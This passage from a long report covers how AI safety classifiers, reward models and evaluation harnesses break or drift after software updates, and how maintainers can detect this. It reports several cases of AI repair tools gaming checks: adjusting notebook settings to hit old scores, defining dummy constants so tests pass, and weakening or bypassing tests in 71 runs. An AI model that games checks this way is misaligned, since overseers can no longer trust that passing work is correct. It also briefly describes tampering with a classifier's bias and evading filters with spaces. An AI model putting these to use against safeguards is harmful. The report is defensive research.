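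Restricted loaders blocked every malicious file in Kellas and colleagues' test, but they also reject good ones. PyTorch uses the same list of allowed functions for every model. PickleBall makes a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code to find which functions its genuine models need. This takes a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. If a file refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and stops the program only if the model tries to use it.

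PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted mode. Most of the difference came from flair and from libraries for images and sound. Both loaders accepted all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a popular library for comparing texts. PickleBall accepted only 15 of the 51 models from the image library YOLOv11, and PyTorch accepted none. Most users would probably find that PyTorch's mode loads more than 62.3% of their models. In a separate check of 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, 15.4% contained a file that PyTorch's mode would refuse.

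One of PickleBall's failures was a case of software decay. A speech model used a class from an earlier version of its library, PyAnnote. The library still contained an empty stand-in for that class so that old models would load, but PickleBall's analysis left it off the list because nothing else used it.

Both loaders got perfect detection scores by blocking all 84 files labelled malicious, but Qin and colleagues later inspected one of those files, a Twitter sentiment classifier, and concluded that it was harmless. Blocking it was therefore an error that the scores counted as a success. A loader that blocks every known malicious file can also still have flaws, such as the two vulnerabilities in PyTorch's restricted mode. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they knew of no such attack on PickleBall.

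### Conversion, trusted sources, signatures and isolation

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes the need for a restricted loader, but somebody still has to open the pickle file once to convert it. Hugging Face's conversion service does this on its own servers. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer published a way to hijack the service through a model submitted for conversion. A converted file from a third party is therefore only as trustworthy as the service that produced it. Casey and colleagues think Hugging Face released an improved version of the conversion tool in the following weeks.

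Conversion can also go wrong without an attacker. Casey and colleagues quote developers who got corrupted files, worse results, or the output of the original model instead of the refined one. They suggest that safetensors may damage models, but their evidence is a handful of user reports. A fault in the conversion or loading code would explain the problems just as well, since the format only stores the numbers it receives. Hugging Face's developers said that the tool compares the model's outputs before and after conversion but not its hidden states, so a classifier that reads its score from the hidden states would need its own check.

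Many people rely on getting model files from sources they trust. More than 500 of the models that Kellas and colleagues found were available only in pickle format came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, and few users would expect an attack from those companies. But trusting a company means trusting everyone who can change its files. In one of the discussions that Casey and colleagues collected, Hugging Face's developers warned that an attacker who obtained one employee's password could replace a weights file for all its users.

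A digital signature can reveal such a replacement. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs that number with a secret key. Users recalculate the number and check the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if an attacker without the secret key has changed the file, but it passes if the file was already malicious when the publisher signed it. Developers who have moved on from a classifier may never sign it, but an operator can record the hash of the copy in use and compare it with the hash of any later download.

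Isolation limits the damage if a file runs code. When Qin and colleagues couldn't tell whether a PyTorch file used pickle, they tried to load it in a container separated from the rest of the computer. This works well for inspecting a file, because nobody relies on the container's output. With a live filter, isolation could stop harmful code from reaching customer records or other servers, but the code would still control the program that produces the verdicts, and the application would act on them.

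### What safetensors does not protect against

A safetensors file stores a model's weights but not the code needed to run it. Transformers includes that code for well-known designs. Other models come with their own Python files, which Transformers runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Those files can do anything a pickle file can, so storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect the user from them.

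The loading script for QwenTox, a toxicity classifier listed on AlphaNeural, has three places where downloaded code could run. It turns on `trust_remote_code` for both the base model and the tokenizer, then loads the final classification layer from a separate PyTorch file. Nothing suggests that any of these parts is malicious, but a user who checked only that the base model's weights were in safetensors format would have missed all three risks.

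Safetensors also doesn't verify that the weights are the right ones. If somebody lowers the constant that a classifier adds to each raw score by 2, a message that it rated 82% likely to be harmful drops to 38% and passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5. The altered file is still valid, and a scanner that looks for code would find nothing. A signature or a recorded hash would reveal the change if the operator has one from before the file was altered.

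## Should a safeguard's software be frozen or kept up to date?

Freezing a safeguard's software preserves its behaviour but leaves every known vulnerability in place, while updating removes vulnerabilities but can change the results. Security rules required the team with the GPT-2 classifier to stop using an old version of Transformers, and the new version changed the classifier's scores.

A frozen safeguard also gets harder to run over time. A PyTorch release that predates a new generation of GPUs may not work on them, so the operator has to keep the old hardware running. If the operator needs to reinstall the safeguard, some of the old packages may no longer be available.

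No published study seems to have compared freezing software with updating it for a safety classifier, a reward model or an evaluation harness. Evidence from other software supports keeping a complete stored copy of the version that works and regularly updating a second copy.

### Pinning for a year

The most detailed figures on the drawbacks of freezing come from JavaScript projects. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated how the dependencies of a large sample of projects would have changed between September 2022 and September 2023. The projects used npm, JavaScript's main package manager, which finds and installs a project's libraries. One simulation kept the version ranges each project's developers had written, and the other pinned every direct dependency. Neither included manual updates.

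| Average per project | Original version ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Automatic updates | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Links that still allow automatic updates | 432 | 428 |

On average, pinning left projects with more vulnerable and outdated packages. Large projects raise these averages, though, and the median number of vulnerable dependencies was zero under both policies.

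The last row shows that pinning direct dependencies closed hardly any of the links through which a malicious release, published by an attacker under a trusted package's name, could arrive. Most of those links run from one dependency to another, and a project's own developers don't control them. This result is more surprising because people often pin to protect themselves from such releases.

In the fitted model, pinning multiplies a project's number of open links by roughly exp(−0.519 + 0.084 ln n), where n is the number of dependencies. That is a 23% reduction with 20 dependencies, no change with 498, and an increase of about 13% with 2,000. According to He and colleagues, the reversal comes from the way npm chooses versions. npm can install several versions of a package side by side, while Python's usual installer, pip, allows only one, so the reversal may not occur in a Python safeguard.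 The extra vulnerabilities are more likely to occur in Python too, because an old version misses security fixes in any language.

Opinions on pinning depend on which risk people have in mind. In a 2020 survey, most npm developers preferred version ranges. In a later survey about malicious releases, specialists and developers ranked pinning among the three most cost-effective defences.

### What each way of freezing preserves

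| What the operator keeps | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions of direct dependencies | The libraries that the project names | Indirect dependencies, Python, the operating system, the graphics driver |
| A lock file | All library versions, direct and indirect | Python and system libraries in most cases, and the driver |
| A stored container image | Every file in the container | The driver, the hardware and any online service |
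| A container recipe, rebuilt later | The installation commands | Anything the commands don't fix to an exact version |

A package manager works out which package versions fit together, then records them in a lock file. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, compared seven package managers and interviewed 15 developers. Many lock files let the package manager check that a downloaded package is the same as before. The developers generally trusted lock files, but some found them hard to read or complained that they got updates late.

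A lock file protects only the project it belongs to. As He et al. point out, a library can't pass its lock file on to the programs that use it. A lock file in LiteLLM would therefore not have prevented the FastAPI crash for Fiddler's customers, who each needed a lock file of their own.

The word "container" can refer to a stored image or to the recipe for building one, and the two preserve different things. An image is the finished copy of the software. A recipe, called a Dockerfile in Docker, is a list of commands. It might tell Docker to start from Python 3.13 and install the packages listed in a certain file. If that file doesn't give version numbers, every rebuild installs the newest versions.

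In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had worked between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still produced an image. The researchers could compare the packages in 1,096 of the new images with those in the originals. Only 573 had the same set of packages, ignoring versions, and only 70 had the same version of every package.

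In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) got a working image from 56% of 2,000 repositories with a Dockerfile. Some of those Dockerfiles may never have worked, which probably explains part of the difference from 72%. Only 2.7% of the images that built were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt. A changed timestamp is enough to fail that test, so a safeguard can give the same scores without passing it. However, identical rebuilds would let users confirm that an image came from its published Dockerfile.

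Malka and colleagues found that the usual advice for writing recipes, such as pinning versions, had only small effects. Recipes from Docker's official collection did better, with 106 of 121 still building. The researchers also point to Nix and Guix, package managers that have a better record of repeatable builds and can produce container images.

A stored image avoids these problems as long as it remains available. Developers had uploaded 3,620 of the original images to online registries, but 2,079 of them were no longer accessible. An operator who wants to preserve a working version should therefore keep a private copy. For a model like Llama Guard 4, the weights alone take up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

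### Why MHub.ai rebuilds its containers

The MHub.ai platform packages trained medical imaging models for jobs such as outlining the lungs on a CT scan. Like safety classifiers, its 30 models have fixed weights, and users expect the same output for the same input. In this respect they are a closer comparison than the Kaggle notebooks, which train a new model on every run.

Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *MHub.ai* why pinning dependencies wasn't enough for them. Pinning every dependency works only if each of those dependencies also pins its own, which a model's developer can't control. Many developers also allow small updates to get security patches, and a single update can break a model or change its output. A lock file would solve the first problem but not the second.

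The platform puts each model in its own container with its weights and libraries, so two models that need incompatible libraries can run on the same machine. Including the weights matters because some containers download them at startup, and even a stored image of such a container depends on a file that somebody else could change or delete.

MHub.ai could keep its finished images forever, but Nürnberg and colleagues consider this impractical because they want to keep improving the software that all the models share. Every recipe starts from the newest version of a common base image, so a rebuild can introduce unintended changes. The team accepts this risk and compares each rebuilt model's output with a stored reference before publishing the model.

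Under this policy, contributors have to supply sample data, detailed documentation and a standard interface for each model. Users need Docker, which some institutions don't let them install because installation requires administrator rights. The paper describes how the platform works but doesn't test whether rebuilding is better than freezing.

### New containers for 443 old notebooks

In an experiment from April 2026, Samuel and colleagues put 443 biomedical notebooks from 116 repositories into containers. The experiment did not test freezing, because the researchers had no images from the time when the notebooks were written. Instead, a program built new images on Python 3.10. It took the dependencies from each repository's own list, if there was one, and from the import statements in the code, which give a package's name but no version.

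The paper reports that containers resolved 66.7% of earlier dependency failures, meaning that dependencies now installed for 64 of the 96 repositories where they had failed in an earlier study. But many failures had moved from the installation to the run, and 384 of the 443 notebooks still raised an error. The most common error, in 172 notebooks, was a module that Python couldn't find. Another 93 notebooks tried to open a missing file.

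The other main result is that 53.7% of the notebooks had low output fidelity. For each notebook, Samuel and colleagues calculated

score = cells with identical output / all code cells,

and they counted anything from 0 to 0.2 as low. A notebook with ten code cells gets 0.2 if two of them match. The measure is strict, because a cell that prints the time of day will never match. The researchers found random numbers, clock readings or similar sources of variation in 114 notebooks.

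They attribute the low scores largely to errors during the run and to code whose results naturally vary. Errors are probably the bigger cause. Only 59 notebooks finished without an error, so at least 179 of the 238 with low scores had one. The 53.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often a working program silently changes its results.

Having a dependency list made little difference. Notebooks from repositories with one had an average score of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the others.

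### AI models that repair the code

A maintainer can adapt old code to a new environment instead of preserving the old one. Jin and colleagues found that 26% of Kaggle notebooks still matched their old scores, but only 12% did with downgraded libraries. They also built a tool that uses a language model to adapt notebooks. The tool runs a notebook in a current container and gives the model the code, any error messages, the new score and the old score it should reach. The model rewrites the notebook and the tool runs it again, for up to 16 rounds.

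Jin and colleagues tried the tool on 8,210 notebooks that no longer reproduced their scores.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks that became reproducible | 3,292 (40.1%) | 3,683 (44.9%) |
| Checked notebooks that kept the same function | 71.5% | 52.7% |
| Average cost per notebook | $0.65 | less than $0.01 |

For the second row, two annotators compared 368 before-and-after pairs of notebooks by hand for each model. GPT-OSS-120b, which anyone can download, restored more notebooks but changed the behavior of more of them. The checked sample seems to include notebooks that the tool failed to repair, so multiplying the first two rows wouldn't give the share of faithful repairs.

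Almost half of the mismatches came from a step called score calibration. If a notebook ran without errors but did not reproduce its old score, the model could make small changes to the notebook's settings or method to bring the score closer. The notebook could then pass because of these changes.

A repaired safeguard could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a classifier used to flag 5% of a set of messages and flags only 3% after an update. A repair tool given the 5% target could lower the threshold until the classifier meets it, but the classifier might not flag the same messages as before.

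### Repairs that pass their tests

Other studies judge a repair by whether the program passes its tests. Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026), in *TimeMachine-bench*, ran the tests of Python projects from GitHub twice, once with libraries from the date of the code and once with libraries from July 2025. They rebuilt the old set by hiding from the installer every package released after the code's date. This also covers indirect dependencies, which Jin and colleagues' method missed. Of the projects that passed their tests with the old libraries, 36.8% failed at least one with the new ones.

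The researchers chose 100 of the broken projects that a programmer could fix within two hours and gave them to 11 language models. Claude Sonnet 4 got 99 of them to pass, GPT-5 got 91 and Llama 3.3, the weakest, got 52. Claude Sonnet 4 also made unnecessary changes. On average, only 78% of the lines it edited were lines the human programmer had also changed.

One of its repairs passed the tests but may have introduced an error. A networking library had moved some constants, so the program crashed when it tried to import them. The model looked for them in several places, then defined dummy constants instead. This stopped the crash, but any untested code that relied on the real values could now be wrong. If the constants had been a safety classifier's hazard codes, the filter might have run normally without recognising any hazard.

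Models succeed much less often when they can't see the tests. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, built DepBench from 203 real updates in five programming ecosystems, including only ten in Python. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 updates (49.3%). GPT-5.5 is newer than any model in the TimeMachine-bench study, so the lower rate probably reflects the hidden tests and harder tasks. Newer models may well do better. Instructions to read the migration guide, update the whole project and test the changes raised the best combination's success rate to about 57%, a relative increase of 15%.

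Across all ten combinations, 1,262 runs failed. In 31.5% of these, the repaired program ran but behaved wrongly, and in 71 runs the model weakened or bypassed the tests. The shares are approximate because AI models labelled the failures, and their labels often differed at first.

The chance of noticing a wrong repair depends on the inputs used to check it. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. One change made Python's `sum()` more accurate, so its results no longer matched the totals in an old ledger. For each task, the researchers prepared a set of possible repairs and ran them all. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note, cut this to 6.5%.

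The extra input helped less with complete programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model. That model made few mistakes, but among its wrong programs that ran cleanly, the share accepted fell only from 71% to 48%. Chen and colleagues did not test safeguards, but the RewardBench investigation suggests that an unusual input for one might be a text over the length limit. The truncation fault in that investigation affected only such texts, so a check on short messages would have missed it.

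A release note can't help if it leaves out the change, as happened to the GPT-2 team. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes BBCFixer, a repair tool for this situation. It runs a failing test with both the old and the new version of a library and looks for the point where their behaviour differs. The method needs a failing test and an old version that still runs, so even a team that always updates has good reason to keep a frozen copy.

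### Policies between freezing and updating

An operator can keep a frozen copy in a container and cut it off from the internet and other systems. Benchmark developers already use frozen containers. Luo and colleagues, for instance, gave each DepBench task its own prebuilt image so that every agent started with the same files. The main costs are storage and suitable hardware. As with an unsafe model file, isolation only limits the damage from an attack, and a live filter remains exposed because it has to process messages from strangers.

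A team can also update on a schedule, working from a lock file and letting a program such as Dependabot or Renovate propose new versions. Updating every 30 days is a possible compromise that He and colleagues mention but didn't simulate. Some updates break things, and somebody has to fix them. Luo and colleagues found 4,660 proposals from such programs that people accepted only after changing code or tests by hand. Automatic checks can also miss faults. In September 2026, Spotify reported that an automated update had passed its checks, then failed in use and affected customers.

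With long-term support, a vendor keeps fixing security flaws in an old version without adding features. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has releases with five years of standard support, and both Jin's and Samuel's teams ran their experiments on one. Support for the operating system doesn't cover copies of PyTorch or Transformers that an operator installs separately, and most of the changed scores in safeguards and similar models came from libraries like these. Debian, another version of Linux, includes its own PyTorch package, but security fixes can arrive late, as happened with PyTorch 2.6.0. It is difficult for operators to add the fixes to an old version themselves, as the user who tried to copy ten security changes into PyTorch 2.1.2 found.

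No one has published a test of any of these policies on a safeguard. The closest practical example is Ai2's pair of RewardBench containers, which are built around different versions of PyTorch, but Ai2 offers them as a convenience and hasn't compared them with other policies.

The best choice probably depends on the tool. A frozen image suits a harness that compares models over several years, because its results need to be stable and it can often run offline. A public-facing classifier needs security fixes, and its operator has to recheck the threshold after each update. A reward model can stay frozen during a training run, because a change halfway through would alter what the model being trained is learning, and its owner can update it between runs.

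## How can maintainers check that a safeguard still works after an update?

Maintainers can run the same inputs through a safeguard before and after an update and compare the results. For this they need a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs stored with the outputs of a version that worked. Without one, they will notice a crash but probably miss a change that raises no error. Only 5 of the 57 evaluation harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied can send an alert when scores fall, so maintainers will usually have to make the comparison themselves.

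### Rerunning a reference set

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that companies keep a small, frozen set of tests for their most important tasks and for failures they have already seen. They would rerun these tests whenever they change the language model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection. The tests check for specific faults, such as weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data, so the new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word. The list of triggers omits updates to libraries and inference engines, which can also change a safeguard's results.

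*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that automates the comparison for text classifiers. It stores the test set with a hash, so nobody can change it unnoticed, and keeps the last accepted version's predictions to compare with the next version's. It also makes small edits to the test texts, such as adding a space or a typo, that should not change the label.

In tests on four versions of a BERT-type classifier, Alteron flagged 16 harmful changes in 81 comparisons. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the texts that both versions classified correctly, the share that kept the same label after extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. The classifiers were not safeguards, and the updates were retraining and compression, not new libraries. The result still matters for filters because people can add spaces to try to get past them.

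If a maintainer adjusts a safeguard after an update, the final check needs test examples that weren't used to make the adjustment. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a filter for AI agents, describes using one pool of examples to propose changes and separate pools to decide whether to accept them. Whoever proposes a change can't alter the labels or approve the proposal. These rules guard against repairs like those that matched a Kaggle notebook's old score by adjusting its settings.

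### An example from Colombian labour statistics

A well-documented example of a reference set comes from outside AI safety. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (Vera-Jaramillo, 2026) estimates monthly employment figures for 33 territories back to 1993. Its software keeps eight finished datasets as a reference. If a new calculation for the same period differs from them by more than a tenth of a person, the run normally stops until somebody approves a new reference.

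Vera-Jaramillo repeated the calculation with different library versions.

| Software | Largest difference from the reference |
|---|---|
| The locked versions | None; the files were identical to the last byte |
| Newest numerical libraries, same minor release of the boosting library | 0.01 of a person |
| A later minor release of the boosting library | 38,900 people in the working-age population of a territory |

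A boosting library, such as XGBoost, builds a model from many small decision trees. The difference of 0.01 is rounding noise, which the tolerance allows. The later boosting library also changed the national labour force figure by up to 1,050 people. This is a very small share of the total, so checking only that figure would have given little warning of the larger changes in individual territories.

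The program still ran with the later minor release, but some of its results changed. Vera-Jaramillo now restricts the project to one minor series of the library and treats moving to a later one as a change of method.

The comparison doesn't show which version gives better estimates. Part of the system retrains on every run, so it most closely resembles a safety classifier that its owner retrains after a library update. A classifier with fixed weights would avoid this particular risk.

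Setting the tolerance is harder when the hardware changes, because tree models can give slightly different results on different processors. On another type of computer, the software therefore accepts changes of up to 12% of a column's typical value if its other checks pass, but a limit that wide could hide a real change.

### Comparing decisions in pairs

Suppose a filter catches 1,900 of 2,000 harmful prompts before an update and 1,880 after it. The catch rate has fallen from 95% to 94%, and the operator wants to know whether the drop could be due to chance.

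| | Caught after the update | Missed after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 1,870 | 30 |
| Missed before | 10 | 90 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 40 prompts whose result changed. If the update had made the filter neither better nor worse, about half of these changes should have gone each way. The test compares the 30 losses with the 10 gains:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

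Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the update probably made the filter worse on prompts like these.

A common mistake is to treat the two runs as if they had used different prompts:

z = (0.95 − 0.94) / √(0.945 × 0.055 × 2/2000) ≈ 1.4

This gives a p-value of about 0.17, so most people would dismiss the result as chance. But the calculation allows for one version getting harder prompts by chance, and both versions got the same prompts.

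In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided McNemar's test, which checks only whether the model got worse. They provide a script that runs it on results from the LM Evaluation Harness. In their experiments on general-purpose models, the test detected an accuracy drop of 0.3 percentage points on about 20,000 questions. It also flagged a compressed model whose accuracy had fallen from 57% to 18% when run in vLLM. A spot check in Transformers showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in vLLM.

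Some results change even when nothing is wrong. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Switching the inference engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the answers. None of these changes significantly lowered accuracy. A filter that outputs a single word should vary less, and its operator can measure the normal variation by running the old version twice.

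The number of changed answers alone is an unreliable sign that a model has become less accurate. Two lower-precision versions of Llama 3.1 8B each changed about 9% of the results, but only one was clearly less accurate than the original.

McNemar's test can also mislead an operator who looks only at the p-value. If an updated safeguard misses 200 harmful prompts that the old version caught, and catches 200 others that the old version missed, the test statistic is 0, even though 400 decisions have changed. The newly missed prompts might all be about weapons and the newly caught ones all about insults, so somebody should read them.

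In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe fixing a bug in their own harness for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The harness had been averaging in empty padding entries when it computed scores, much as the GPT-2 classifier on Hugging Face's forum seems to have done. The fix changed the results of 11 of the 506 tests, but accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5% because six results improved and five got worse.

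Another change to the harness raised accuracy by 2.6 points, although the model got two fewer tests right. Huo and colleagues ran each test under four settings. When the results split two to two, they excluded the test from the accuracy figure. Accuracy rose because the number of tests counted fell from 470 to 442.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an operator who tests a harmless update every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. A stricter level causes fewer false alarms but makes small drops in performance harder to detect.

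### Checking the threshold

The example above contains only harmful prompts, so maintainers can't use it to tell whether the filter has started to block more harmless ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for guardrail probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states and flag a prompt if its score reaches a threshold. Research they cite has informed the use of such probes to limit misuse of Google's Gemini models.

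Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to an updated language model without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or dropped by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would block about 141 more of every 1,000 harmless messages.

AUROC, a common measure of quality, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same if they all rise by the same amount. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that adds 1.3 standard deviations to every score would push about 15% of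 harmless prompts over that threshold without changing AUROC.

Shire and Kim's check needs only a stored set of harmless prompts. Maintainers score these with the updated model and use the average and spread of the scores to estimate how many prompts will now be flagged. In a larger group of comparisons across several model layers, the check caught 92% of the cases where the flagging rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It correctly passed 90% of the other cases.

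Choosing a new threshold using stored or fresh harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first part of the study. The filter could nevertheless catch fewer harmful prompts than before, which an operator can measure only with labelled harmful examples.

The updates in this study changed the language model's weights. A library update does not change them and may well shift the scores less, so the figure of 11 in 18 is not an estimate for library updates. The same check would work for both kinds of update because it uses only the scores.

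### What a fixed set cannot show

A reference set can miss a fault that affects few messages. If a fault affects a share r of all messages, the chance that a random sample of n messages contains none of them is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

A random set of 500 messages has about a 61% chance of missing a fault that affects one message in 1,000, and a random set of 2,000 has about a 14% chance. Most reference sets are not random samples, so they may leave out whole types of message, such as very long texts.

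Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computing time by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. In ten runs with some randomness, one model got 5,604 of a benchmark's 12,032 questions either right every time or wrong every time. Removing such questions almost halved the set, and the remaining questions still showed most of the changes caused by two lower-precision versions of the model. For a filter, this would concentrate the set on borderline messages, where a small change in the score can reverse the decision. But a few easy items are worth keeping, because a broken chat template could change even those results.

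A test can miss faults if its conditions differ from those of the live system. Scoring messages one at a time, for example, can't reveal faults that depend on batch size or padding. A test on a separate server can also miss a fault on the live servers, as happened with Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025.

Results that stay the same after an update may still be wrong. If maintainers recorded the reference results with a faulty version, the first correct version will appear to fail the check. Users who fixed their Skywork reward model by upgrading flash-attn knew which scores were right only because Skywork had published the expected values. Maintainers also need fresh examples as well as fixed ones, because old messages don't test whether a filter recognises new slurs or new kinds of attack.

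### When the test itself changes

Evaluation harnesses also need updates, which can make new scores incomparable with old ones. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that the collection labels each test with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as a new time limit, prompt or scoring rule, and the letter advances when only the way of starting the test has changed.

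MLE-bench went from version 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026. Version 3-A dropped a competition that was no longer available, and 4-B raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. If someone had tested GPT-4o on 3-A and GPT-5 on 4-B, some or all of GPT-5's lead could have come from the extra time.

Inspect Evals suggests either rerunning the old model on the new test or running the new model on the old test. Both can be expensive. Rerunning an old model such as GPT-4o will also become impractical once OpenAI has shut it down, and an old test runs only if its packages still install.

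The LM Evaluation Harness also gives its tasks version numbers. It saves these with the results, along with details of the software environment, so readers can see whether two scores came from the same setup. A recent release, EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), uses Transformers as the reference and includes a script for checking vLLM's results against it. This helps find faults in vLLM, but Transformers changes too, so maintainers have to record which version they used as the reference.

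Terminal-Bench's developers have rules for deciding which old results they can keep. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* applies semantic versioning to each task.

| Type of change to a task | What happens to earlier results |
|---|---|
| Patch: no meaningful effect on scores | The old results still count |
| Minor: only the grading program changed, and it runs in its own container | The program grades the agents' saved work again |
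| Major: the agent's environment changed significantly | The agents do the task again |

This saves a lot of money, because most updates affect only a few tasks. But maintainers have to judge correctly whether a change has a meaningful effect. The padding repair in Huo and colleagues' harness changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a maintainer could easily have labeled it a patch.

Before accepting a new or changed task, the developers check that a known correct solution gets full marks and that an agent that does nothing gets none. They also tell an agent to cheat and check that it fails. A safety test that counts harmful actions would need a different do-nothing check, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score.

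### Two tests of the checks themselves

Comparing library versions is quicker than rerunning a reference set. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python tool that saves a small record next to a model file, with the file's hash, the Python version and the versions of certain libraries. Before the model is next loaded, the tool compares this record with the current environment. Verifying the hash of a one-gigabyte file took about 3.3 seconds.

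Dhekne tested Modelstamp in 14 scenarios, each of which saved a model in one environment and checked it in another. The tool reported all ten changes to relevant libraries, including a small scikit-learn update from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. It raised no alarm in the four control scenarios, including one that updated a library the model didn't use. Dhekne chose the scenarios to check that the tool follows its own rules, so the 14 correct results don't measure its detection rate for real updates.

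Modelstamp would be of limited use for most current guard models. It tracks the versions of nine packages, including scikit-learn and XGBoost, but not PyTorch or Transformers. The operator of a Llama Guard model would get no warning about changes to the libraries most likely to affect the model's scores. The tool also doesn't cover GPU drivers or hosted services. When it finds a different version, it can't detect whether the model's results have changed, and by default it gives a warning and loads the model anyway.

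In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) tested whether research projects' existing checks detect a deliberate change. The "safeguards" in the title are tests and example scripts, not safety filters. Shulepov selected 39 cases from public projects before running any of them. Each case had one planned change and one existing check.

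Most of the projects no longer ran, so only 13 of the 39 cases could be evaluated at first. Shulepov then rebuilt the software environments for some of the others, without editing their code or weakening their checks, which raised the total to 24. In one of these, a looser version requirement still installed the same version, leaving 23 cases with a real change.

| Deliberate change | Cases | Caught |
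|---|---|---|
| Looser version requirement, which installed a newer library | 4 | 2 |
| Different random seed | 8 | 0 |
| Training and test data split without keeping the categories in proportion | 6 | 0 |
| Different number of parts in cross-validation | 5 | 0 |

The checks detected 2 of the 23 changes. In both cases, the check only tested whether the program finished without an error, so the newer library probably made it crash. The checks detected none of the changes to random seeds, data splits or cross-validation.

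The 8.7% figure is a rather harsh measure. Eleven of the 23 checks were example scripts, which developers write to show how a program works, and a good test may rightly accept a different random seed. The sample was also small and not random. Even with a random sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. But the study shows why passing a project's own tests is weak evidence that its results haven't changed.

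### When a classifier gives no answer

A reference set normally tests a classifier that is working, so it doesn't show how the application handles a message when the classifier crashes or takes too long. An update can change this behavior too.

Some filters block a message whenever the classifier fails to return a usable answer. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding agents. It blocks a prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, can't be reached or returns something the filter can't interpret. The reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences the programmer. If a broken template made the classifier output gibberish, the filter would block every prompt and programmers would soon complain.

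Palo Alto Networks' filter blocks messages by default when its service is unavailable. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* says that operators can let messages through instead, but that the filter always blocks them when there is a configuration error.

Mend's *error handling* describes the opposite default, in which a request can continue if one of Mend's checks fails to run, and the result contains a note called `execution_failed`. A strict setting raises an error instead, so the application can block the request.

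A single filter can also treat similar faults differently. By default, Fiddler blocks messages if its service can't be reached but lets them through after an internal timeout. An operator who tests only by disconnecting the network might conclude that the filter blocks messages after any error.

Fiddler warns that versions of the LiteLLM gateway below 1.91.0 accept a setting called `fail_on_error` but silently ignore it. Versions below 1.87.0 also report blocked requests with code 500, which normally means a server fault, instead of 400. A monitoring program that counts server faults would therefore register successful blocks as an outage. Neither problem is visible in the configuration file, so the operator has to cause a fault on a test system and see what happens.

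In live use, operators can count the messages that the safeguard did not check. With Azure OpenAI, for example, they can search the replies for the code `content_filter_error`, which marks an unfiltered request according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. An increase in this code after an update would be a sign of trouble, even if the filter correctly classified every message it checked.

### What laboratories disclose and official guidance asks for

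AI laboratories seem to have published little about how they check their safety classifiers after software updates, apart from Anthropic's promise of continuous tests after its 2025 faults. Figures on how often an update changes a classifier's error rate would be more useful to other operators, but no laboratory appears to have released any.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't specifically call for a new test after each software change. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Its possible safeguards include filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Developers should keep assessing risks after release and update their safety report if they have reason to believe its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include a material change in the model's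 abilities or use, but not a new library or inference engine. An update that badly weakened a filter could still require an updated report, though the developer might not know this without testing the filter.

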